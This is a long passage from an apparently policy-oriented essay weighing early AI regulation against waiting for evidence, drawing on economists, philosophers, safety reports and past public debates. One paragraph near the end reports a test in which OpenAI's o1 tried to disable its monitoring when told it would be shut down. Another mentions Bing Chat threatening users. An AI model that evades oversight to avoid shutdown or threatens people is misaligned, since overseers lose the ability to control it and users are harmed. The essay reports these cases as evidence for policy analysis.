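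prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, gives a more practical plan for waiting. The writer, a chartered engineer who works on complex software, worries that early rules can restrict the experiments people need to understand a risk, so that uncertainty justifies the rules and the rules preserve the uncertainty. Engineers may also build a rule's requirements into their systems, where they remain after the government has repealed it. The post proposes an observatory that would collect data and reports of incidents and near misses, with a direct route to officials who could quickly restrict a particular use. Evidence from tests and near misses would let them act before anyone was hurt.

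This is a much better plan than doing nothing, but it requires early commitments. Someone has to fund the observatory, companies may have to share data they would prefer to keep private, and officials need legal powers before the emergency. Many signatories of the July statement would probably count the observatory among the institutions they asked for.

### Early rules and lost benefits

Cochrane's other main argument is that governments usually slow down a new technology to protect someone from competition. They protect taxi firms from Uber, and then Uber's drivers from Waymo's driverless cars. AI companies also have a motive to ask for protection. A developer might spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date within about six months, and would be eager to stop rivals from building on its ideas. Cochrane is therefore a little suspicious when people from these companies sign a call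 for guardrails.

A rule can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. If every developer had to spend $20 million on safety tests, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, and one with $40 million would spend half.

Cochrane also fears censorship. A regulator that had to approve chatbots before release could ask them who won the 2020 election, or what happened in Tiananmen Square, and reject those whose answers it disliked. This objection is serious if officials have a general power to decide whether a model is "safe", but less so if the law limits them to specific tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

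#### Nuclear power

Cochrane gives nuclear power as an example of the benefits people lose to regulation. He says that vague fears stopped it for a generation, and that this caused the climate problem and made electricity expensive. He overstates the effect on the climate, since power stations are only one source of greenhouse gases, but more reactors could have replaced a lot of coal.

The nuclear case does not support waiting as well as Cochrane suggests. Commercial reactors had been running for more than 20 years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany sped up its reactor closures after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. If these were overreactions, they were responses to problems that had already appeared. A government that waits for an AI disaster could also overreact, with less time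 to think.

Nuclear power is not a good example of an industry using rules to keep out competitors, either. The companies that built reactors lost business, and Cochrane does not say who gained.

#### Genetically modified crops

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops are a better example for Cochrane, because governments imposed them early, in response to suspected harms. He says that Europeans went without the benefits for a generation, and that Europe is now trying to stop children in poorer countries from getting rice enriched with vitamin A. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the harvests from crops that farmers never planted.

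American farmers began planting these crops on a large scale in the 1990s, so European governments could learn from the results without taking the same risk. They gave up fairly little by waiting a few years, but lack of evidence became a weaker reason to wait with each harvest. The case therefore supports putting an end date on early restrictions, or requiring governments to renew them, at least as much as it supports having none.

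Cochrane finds it hard to think of a government that successfully steered a new technology. When Bourne suggested the advance orders for mRNA vaccines, Cochrane agreed they were a great example. Governments promised to buy those vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so an early commitment can speed up a technology as well as slow it down.

Waiting does not prevent regulatory capture. AI companies will still lobby when governments write rules later, and the companies may be larger by then. The danger of capture is a good reason to avoid rules that only big companies can afford to follow, and to debate proposals in public instead of leaving them to officials and industry.

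### McAfee's alternative

The word "steer" in the July statement troubled several economists who welcome AI. Henderson writes in *This is something* that it sounds a lot like government control. McAfee also objects to the word, although he would say AI is "likely to" become radically more powerful, where the signatories say it "may".

McAfee mainly objects to "upstream governance", which means building rules and institutions for effects that nobody has seen yet. He points out that the effects may be mild, existing institutions may cope with them, and some new rules may be bad ideas. He recalls the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments and wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been wise.

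McAfee also worries about public opinion. He once heard the economist Alan Blinder admit that economists had lost the public debate over free trade, and he does not want them to help lose a similar debate over technology. He objects to the signatories opening the discussion with a warning about jobs, but not to having the discussion.

McAfee would replace steering with a quick response, but a quick response takes preparation. A government that wants to support displaced workers within weeks must already have a way to identify and pay them, because it can't build one that fast. One of McAfee's readers replied that after more than a decade, Congress still hasn't dealt with the harm social media does to children. If that delay is typical, anyone relying on a fast response needs to decide parts of it in advance.

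### Suspending state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to make states hold off on regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

In early December 2025, The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* reported that President Donald Trump was preparing an executive order to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. Later that month, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The administration wanted to prevent a "chaotic patchwork" of rules that would burden trade between states and make the country less competitive. This is a reasonable concern, especially for small companies that cannot afford to comply with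 50 different laws.

But a ten-year ban on state rules is itself a commitment, and it goes further than Cochrane, who says governments can react to problems in real time. Under the House bill, a state that discovered a serious harm in the second year would have had to persuade Congress to act or wait another eight years. The ban would also have prevented researchers from gathering useful evidence, such as by comparing a state that requires safety tests with a neighbour that does not. A suspension of a year or two, with a duty to collect data, would have been much closer to waiting for evidence.

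### Resilience when the odds are unreliable

Another argument for restraint starts from the fact that no one has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a policy for this situation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people take time to turn new methods into products and even longer to adopt them. They call this their median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it.

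Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to stop superintelligent AI from escaping human control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They would also treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal in its own right.

An example shows why this appeals to people who distrust estimates of the odds. Suppose AI agents might attack a country's hospitals and power grid, causing $200 billion of damage. Restricting the most capable models would prevent the attack but cost $20 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. Backup systems would cost $1 billion and prevent $40 billion of the damage. They would also prevent an expected $1.5 billion of damage from ordinary power cuts and human hackers, so they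 would be worth buying even if AI agents never attacked.

The backups make sense even for people who agree about almost nothing else. But they cost money, and someone has to choose which hospitals get them first. Reducing uncertainty may also require companies to report accidents or let outsiders examine their models. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore leaves governments with plenty to do. Their argument against drastic commitments is not a reason to postpone discussion or research.

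Resilience has limits too. In the example, the restriction is worth more than the backups once the chance of an attack exceeds about 13 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, no one would be left to recover, so a government has to consider how likely it is.

The other weak point is the assumption that society will have decades to adapt. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that companies can deliver a new model to huge numbers of people through a software update. He expects adoption to be slow in some areas and almost immediate in others. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions would help people tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, so a government could follow their advice and still prepare to change course.

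### When speculation crowds out the present

Cochrane, McAfee, Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about rules, while Alfred Nordmann criticises a kind of discussion. Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at close to atomic scale, to give people new senses or unlimited lifespans. In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann argued that ethicists were spending too much time debating whether this would be good.

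In the mistake Nordmann describes, a speaker begins with something that might happen, then names a consequence that seems to need attention now. The listener starts discussing the consequence and forgets the "if". One of his examples, about AI, is the claim that if machines come to act more independently, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. Someone who starts drafting that law has already assumed that such machines will exist.

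A more extreme example starts with the sound claim that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann says this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that researchers will succeed soon is complicit in murder. A remote possibility is then treated as a reason to fund the research.

Nordmann thinks this does harm because ethical attention is scarce. While ethicists debated machines that could read thoughts, surgeons were already treating patients with brain electrodes that could alter their movements and moods. He also doubts that people today can judge a radically different future, because they would have to apply their own values to people who might not share them.

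King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), turn the point about attention into an argument from justice. Ethicists who spend time on remote possibilities have less time for famine or exploitation. Their best example is "grey goo", a 1986 scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the world. It dominated public ideas about nanotechnology and probably drew attention away from the more ordinary question of whether the new particles were toxic.

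Nordmann was less successful when he turned to AI. Bostrom had written in 2006 that ruling out human-level AI by 2050 was a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously, and called the prospect incredible. By 2025, according to Lazar, general-purpose models could produce almost any content that a talented person could, and Bostrom's advice now looks better than Nordmann's. Nordmann's general warning still stands, but a person's sense of what is incredible is a poor way to decide which possibilities to discuss.

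Nordmann sees nothing wrong with using visions of the future to reflect on what people want now, and he encourages criticism of any vision that researchers are currently being funded to pursue. AI meets that condition, since companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, and some say they are aiming for superintelligence. Lazar suggests asking those companies how the public would keep democratic control of such a system. That question is about what they are doing today, so Nordmann should not object to it.

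### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues summarise her argument, some speculative possibilities would be very good or very bad, and people need to work out which are which so that they can pursue the good and avoid the bad. They therefore have to think about the ethics of things that may never happen. If they refuse, scientists will develop new technologies without moral guidance, and ethicists can only respond to the problems afterwards.

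King and colleagues object that this gives no way to choose which possibilities to consider, and there are far too many to consider them all. Roache had compared the problem to that of rescuing a child trapped in a cave, which most people would attempt even if success was unlikely. King and colleagues add more caves, each with a child inside, and too few rescuers. In that case, they argue, the rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed.

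That is right if each cave holds one child. But suppose one cave holds a single child, whom the rescuers have a 90 per cent chance of saving, and another holds 20 children, with a 10 per cent chance of saving them all. The first rescue would save 0.9 children on average and the second would save two. Roache's point was that unlikely outcomes can deserve attention if enough is at stake. King and colleagues eventually accept a middle position, in which speculation is legitimate but has to compete with present problems. Roache agrees that many possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the time.

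Lazar questions whether attention is scarce in the way Nordmann supposes. A campaign about one danger may distract people from another or make them more interested in both, and we can only find out which from evidence. He thinks discussing a technology in advance is most useful when it is developing fast, could spread soon after its invention, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He believes AI meets all four conditions.

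To avoid the mistake Nordmann describes, Lazar would have ethicists remember that the "if" is still an assumption. He thinks they should consider plausible extensions of existing systems in today's society, and identify particular hazards without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, if AI agents start doing people's shopping and paperwork, and a few large platforms run the agents, those platforms could become more powerful. Identifying that hazard gives designers and regulators something to work on, even if the agents never become reliable enough for most people to use. For more speculative possibilities, Lazar accepts that it is usually better to gather more evidence first.

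Armin Grunwald, another philosopher who answered Nordmann, would allow speculation on two conditions. People must examine how much they know about the future they are describing, and they must not treat the discussion as applied ethics, which is meant to guide action. He calls this kind of discussion explorative philosophy. For example, residents of a city could discuss what they would want from the council if AI did most office work, as long as they were clear about which parts of the scenario were guesses. They might discover that they cared more about having useful work than about income. But the council would need better evidence about local jobs before it spent money on a programme to replace those lost.

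## What are the arguments against waiting for evidence?

Critics of waiting doubt that a council seeking better evidence about local jobs, for example, would get it in time to use it. Developers may replace an AI system before researchers finish studying it, and people may come to depend on it in the meantime. Companies may also keep the most useful evidence to themselves.

### Evidence that comes too late

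The choice between acting early on thin evidence and acting late on better evidence is known as the evidence dilemma. It is a central theme of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report explains that AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects on society. A government that acts too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are then hard to remove, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities might even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

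A finding about AI can go out of date within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). An official who commissioned a study of AI reasoning in March and received it in November could have read an accurate account of models that were already far behind the newest ones.

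The safety report went out of date almost as fast. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the time forecasters answered a survey that spring, Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks that take a person about three hours.

Evidence about harm may stay valid for longer than scores on a set of puzzles, which don't measure harm. Rapid change also weakens the case for early rules, because rules can go out of date too. Some governments regulate only models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which doesn't add to the training total. Major laws usually take years to pass, so the technical details in a bill may be out of date by the time it becomes law.

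More testing before release may not resolve the uncertainty either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested. Some evidence will therefore come only from use, which supports Cochrane's preference for letting people try AI, provided that somebody monitors the results.

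*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that acting late works only if there is no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. The article notes that pollution control has usually caught up in the end, even though millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

Internet security is a well-documented case of entrenchment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) traces the internet's weaknesses to a time when the network served a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers soon saw the danger. A 1976 article recorded 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure.

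Waiting can make a technology harder to change, as happened with the internet. In 1988, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he intended only to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but nobody removed the underlying weaknesses. The American defence department had built the network. As it became commercial, internet providers, content companies, governments and millions of users acquired a stake in how it worked, so anyone who wanted to change the basic design had to persuade far more people.

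Bommasani and colleagues give conflicting figures for the cost of this missed opportunity. They mention both millions of dollars a year and consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States. The case is therefore better evidence that early choices last than of how much they cost. It also does not prove that strict early rules would have been worthwhile, since they might have slowed the internet's growth. Engineers later added encryption to most web traffic, so correction was possible, though slow and expensive.

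Collingridge advised decision makers to choose options that would cost little if they proved wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasting to resolve his dilemma. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted them to ask how quickly they would discover a mistake, how much it would cost to correct (the "control cost"), and how much worse off they would be than if they had chosen correctly. If they couldn't estimate the control cost, he thought they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because they would lose less by abandoning them. He also recommended keeping several technologies available and favouring many small units over a few large ones.

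Suppose the council considering AI software for its housing list can either sign a ten-year contract for €5 million, with a €4 million penalty for leaving, or pay €6 million for a flexible contract with a €0.5 million penalty. The flexible contract costs €1 million more but saves €3.5 million if the software turns out to be a mistake. It is the better choice if the chance of a mistake is above 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29 per cent. Collingridge recognised that flexibility can cost more, since small, adaptable units may lose economies of scale.

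He thought mistakes were hardest to correct in projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. AI data centres involve at least heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners who feared shortages forecast high growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used more electricity because supply was plentiful, so the forecast came true. Something similar could happen if a company built too many data centres and then cut its prices to use the spare capacity. An official who had waited for evidence of demand for AI would then find high demand, partly because the data centres had already been built.

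In their 2018 reassessment, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedies. They like that he emphasizes qualities people can check today, such as whether a project is reversible and open to criticism, instead of predictions about its results. But they point out that he never explained how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how those people could influence decisions when others had more power.

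This gap matters for the council because families on the waiting list would suffer from the software's mistakes, but officials and the supplier would negotiate the contract. An exit clause is little use if the people who notice the mistakes can't get the council to use it. The clause is also much easier to obtain before the council signs than after its staff have relied on the software for five years. Collingridge's remedy therefore still requires early decisions, even though it reduces the need for early knowledge about a technology.

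### How a technology changes the people who judge it

People who wait to see a technology's effects will judge them by the values they hold later, which the technology may have changed. It can change values by making new things possible and by changing how difficult or expensive the old ones are. For example, when a machine makes something easy, people may stop admiring those who can do it by hand.

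Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of users show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with others. Suppose researchers ask people in 2045 whether friendship with software is worse than friendship with a person. Many of those who grew up with AI companions might say no. Researchers couldn't tell from the survey alone whether the early worries were mistaken or people no longer knew what they were missing.

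Rules can change values too. In a 1984 poll that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of Americans opposed laws making people wear seat belts. Today hardly anyone minds, and few would say the change was for the worse. So a change in values is not necessarily harmful, and the values people hold today may not be the right ones. But researchers who want to know what people valued before a technology spread have to ask them before it spreads.

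### Who produces the evidence?

The case for waiting also depends on somebody collecting and publishing the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence about AI is biased in six ways, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some problems.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Such an account could have helped other developers.

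Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can quickly check whether a language model makes openly prejudiced statements and train it to stop. The model may still associate some groups with less flattering words, which is harder to detect.

Another bias is to take harms more seriously if they have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. The record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because a shuttle with a 10 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine flights safely 39 per cent of the time.

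The other three biases concern the researchers. Most come from a few countries, so they may test a model for prejudice about race and gender but overlook caste, which matters greatly in India. They also tend to prioritise performance. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more concern with it than with users' rights or ethical principles. And many researchers depend on the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

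Relying heavily on a few experts is an old problem. Genus and Stirling recall that one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

The biases on this list all tend to hide harms, but other biases exaggerate them. A researcher who gets a chatbot to threaten someone will attract more attention than one who finds nothing unusual, and newspapers report accidents more often than uneventful days. The list is more persuasive about access to information. A company can see how millions of people use its model, but outsiders mostly can't. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 per cent for the effects of their models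 in use. Cochrane relies on the press, universities and civil society to find problems, but they need information from inside the companies to do it.

### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco companies showed how an industry can use calls for more evidence to delay action. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. One 1954 study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and funded organisations that called for further study. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a packet label saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998, the four largest companies settled with the states for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

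Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in the debates about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed calls for better evidence before the government acts and invite readers to guess which is about AI, which is hard to do. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

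The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. The doctor was wrong because strong evidence about smoking already existed. Someone who said the same about a harmless food additive would have been right. Some of today's uncertainty about AI is real, since nobody, including AI companies, knows how many jobs it will destroy by 2040. Bommasani and colleagues also say they don't attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. The precedent is most useful where a company could already know something the public doesn't, such as how often its model has given users dangerous advice. In those cases, it supports making the company disclose what it knows.

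### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they say it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would reduce the ignorance. They propose 15 goals for process rules.

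| Kind of measure | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of advanced models; their intended uses and basic facts; the developer's own risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
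| Scrutiny of the documents | Access for regulators and, with sensitive parts removed, for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' documents as they propose.

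The documents are meant to change behaviour as well as inform people. At present, a company may be legally safer if nobody writes down a danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible flaw by email, because a lawyer could later use the email against the company. If every developer had to assess its risks in writing, developers could no longer avoid leaving a record, and a court could ask why one developer had skipped a test that its competitors ran.

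Pesticide regulation already works partly this way. American regulators evaluate studies of a pesticide's toxicity and can reconsider their decision as the science develops. Nobody has to wait for farm workers to fall ill before studying the chemical. But pesticide rules also include bans, so they go well beyond process regulation.

One objection that Casper and colleagues consider is that their 15 requirements would burden developers. They reply that paperwork costs much less than restrictions on products, and that the biggest developers have already promised to do the hardest parts, such as risk assessments. To spare small companies, a government could apply the rules only to models above a certain training cost or amount of computing power. Both thresholds are poor measures of danger, but Casper and colleagues think that requiring a few harmless models to register would do almost no damage.

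That is fair for registration but too optimistic for an independent risk assessment. If a model will be out of date in six months, as Cochrane suggests, and the developer can't release it until a three-month assessment is finished, the developer loses half of the model's useful life, so a rule about process also limits what the developer can sell. Letting the developer release the model during the assessment would avoid this loss but give the public less protection.

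The second objection is that these rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information about the products it uses. This reply is strong against anyone who wants to keep the public ignorant, but weaker against people who fear that officials will misread an alarming document or that a new agency will look for reasons to expand. Waiting for more evidence wouldn't remove those fears, because they are about how governments use evidence.

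There is also little proof so far that such rules work. Bengio and colleagues note that several governments have introduced disclosure and incident-reporting requirements, but these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

### Where the two camps agree

One of the main targets of this criticism is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published in the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They argue that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only if the evidence of the risks meets "a high evidentiary standard", because a law passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good.

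Casper and colleagues object that the paper's goals for researchers are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, which could let opponents of regulation ask for more research indefinitely. They also report that five of the paper's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had undisclosed ties to technology companies. The authors later added a note saying that some had other affiliations, without naming them. They should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

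The two groups want many of the same things. In their 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues also call for more openness from developers, reports of harmful incidents, and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use. They suggest a register of advanced models and want researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible events with responses, much like a set of triggers.

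The California Report brought the positions closer. Newsom asked for it after vetoing SB 1047, and several of its contributors had also signed the 2024 paper. It takes no side on any particular bill, but its contributors reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They would accept simulations, laboratory tests and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. One of their examples is the oil company ExxonMobil, whose scientists forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

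Climate models rest on well-understood physics, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI will affect a society. Laboratory tests of AI are closer to ordinary evidence. In one, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model information indicating that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to switch off the monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. The test shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in an office or what damage would follow.

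The California Report recommends public disclosure, independent testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, all of which are also among the 15 goals. Bommasani's group also proposes that policymakers help scientists with opposing views try to reach a consensus, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. Bommasani and Casper both worked on the 2026 safety report.

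The two sides still disagree, mainly about which rules are "highly committal". Both would treat a ban on a type of model as a serious commitment and a duty to report accidents as a modest one. A compulsory assessment before release falls between the two, and how much evidence is needed to justify it depends on how long it takes and whether a developer can fail it. Neither side thinks a government should simply wait for more evidence.

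### Preparing before a harm appears

Even after good evidence arrives, preparing a response takes time. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the American government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that governments will have that long to settle the rules for AI.

Suppose a harm from AI would cost a country 100 a year. A response that stops it costs 2 and takes a year to prepare. If the government prepares now, it can use the response as soon as the harm appears. If it waits for the harm, the country loses 100 while officials get ready. Preparing early therefore pays if the probability of the harm, multiplied by 100, is greater than 2, which means a probability above 2 per cent. (The exact threshold is very slightly lower, because a government that waits must still pay the 2 if the harm appears.)

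A longer delay makes the argument stronger. If the response took nine years to prepare, as long as it took to require seat belts, an early start could save up to 900, and the threshold would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that officials know what to prepare. A government might design a retraining scheme for translators it expects AI to put out of work, then find that the real problem is criminals using cloned voices to empty people's bank accounts. If the response has a one-in-ten chance of fitting the harm, preparing early saves an average of 10 when the harm appears, and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent.

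That difference can reverse the decision. If the harm has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the government should prepare a response that is sure to fit, but not one that probably won't. If it prepared the second kind of response for each of 20 such harms, it would spend 40 to save an average of 10. The lead-time argument therefore can't justify preparing for everything that might go wrong.

The government can do better by making its response more likely to suit the harm. Suppose spending 0.5 on research raises the chance of a suitable response from 10 to 50 per cent. The total cost is then 2.5 and the average saving is 50, so preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 5 per cent. Incident reports and independent tests could provide some of that research. Officials could also choose a response that suits many harms, such as backup systems for hospitals.

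Critics such as Cochrane might add that politicians like to use what they have prepared. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance they would adopt the response even if the harm never appeared, at a cost of 30. That adds about 3 to the expected cost of preparing and raises the threshold for a perfectly fitting response from 2 to about 5 per cent. The government could reduce this risk by writing the trigger into law, so that officials can't use the response until the harm reaches a stated level.

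## What has early public deliberation achieved?

A government that prepares early for harms from AI has to decide which harms matter most, and may ask the public to help. Scientists, officials and companies have organised such discussions about several technologies before anyone knew their effects. Some led to rules within two years, and others had no visible effect on policy.

### Asilomar and the city of Cambridge

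In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody knew how likely this was. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary pause in the experiments that worried them most.

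The participants heard reports on the possible hazards and a warning from lawyers about who would be liable for an accident. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the dangers began to look smaller.

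Asilomar shows that people can write rules before an accident and loosen them later. But the guidelines worked partly because a scientist who ignored them could lose a government grant, and AI companies do not depend on such grants. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no say.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents who were not specialists in the field. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the panel recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council wrote these recommendations into local law in February 1977.

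### Danish consensus conferences

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised the country's parliament, began holding consensus conferences. At each one, a panel of about 15 lay people spent two weekends studying a subject and choosing questions. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report they could all accept.

After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament left genetically engineered animals out of a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided to allow the process only for dried spices. Both decisions fitted the panels' advice. Members of parliament might have reached the same decisions anyway, so this doesn't prove that the panels influenced them, but the panels were advising people who had a decision to make.

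Britain copied the method in the 1990s, but its first conference had no clear or agreed link to government policy, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The link was again unclear in a much larger exercise in 2003.

### GM Nation

By 2003 the British had been arguing about genetically modified (GM) food for several years. Shops had stopped selling a GM tomato paste, and protesters had attacked fields where the government was testing how GM crops affected wildlife. Ministers had to decide whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially. On the advice of a commission, they paid for a public debate called GM Nation, and the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, promised to listen to what people said.

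Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, describe it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. It began with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, most of whom had taken no part in the controversy, so that ordinary people's concerns would set the agenda. About 20,000 people then attended more than 600 open meetings over six weeks. The organisers supplied a booklet and a video, and received more than 36,500 completed questionnaires.

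Anyone could come to the meetings, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who roughly reflected the population. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading about GM and keeping diaries, and then met again.

Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The 77 recruits preferred a delay to a ban. According to the Open University, the recruits became more convinced of the medical benefits over the fortnight, but also more worried about the risks. People who blame opposition on ignorance would have expected learning more to simply reassure them.

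The open meetings gave a misleading picture of national opinion. The evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, weighted to match the population, which found 36 per cent opposed to GM, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent undecided, according to press reports republished by the campaign site GMWatch. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that 77 per cent of people in the same survey thought such debates would be useful for other new technologies.

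In March 2004 Beckett agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one type of GM maize, subject to two conditions. Campaigners complained that the debate had been ignored, according to FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004). The government opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, but it based this on field trials that had found harm to wildlife. Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the results of the debate had affected policy.

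Three weeks later, Bayer, the only company authorised to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned its plans, saying the government's constraints made the crop uneconomic (*Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, Times Higher Education, 2004). The 77 recruits got the delay they wanted, but there is no good evidence that they caused it.

GM Nation is a poor test of early deliberation because it came late. GM products had been in British shops since the mid-1990s, and many people at the meetings had already taken sides. The organisers also had little time and a budget of only £500,000. Nobody had said how ministers would weigh the results against the scientific and economic reviews running at the same time.

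### Starting earlier with nanotechnology

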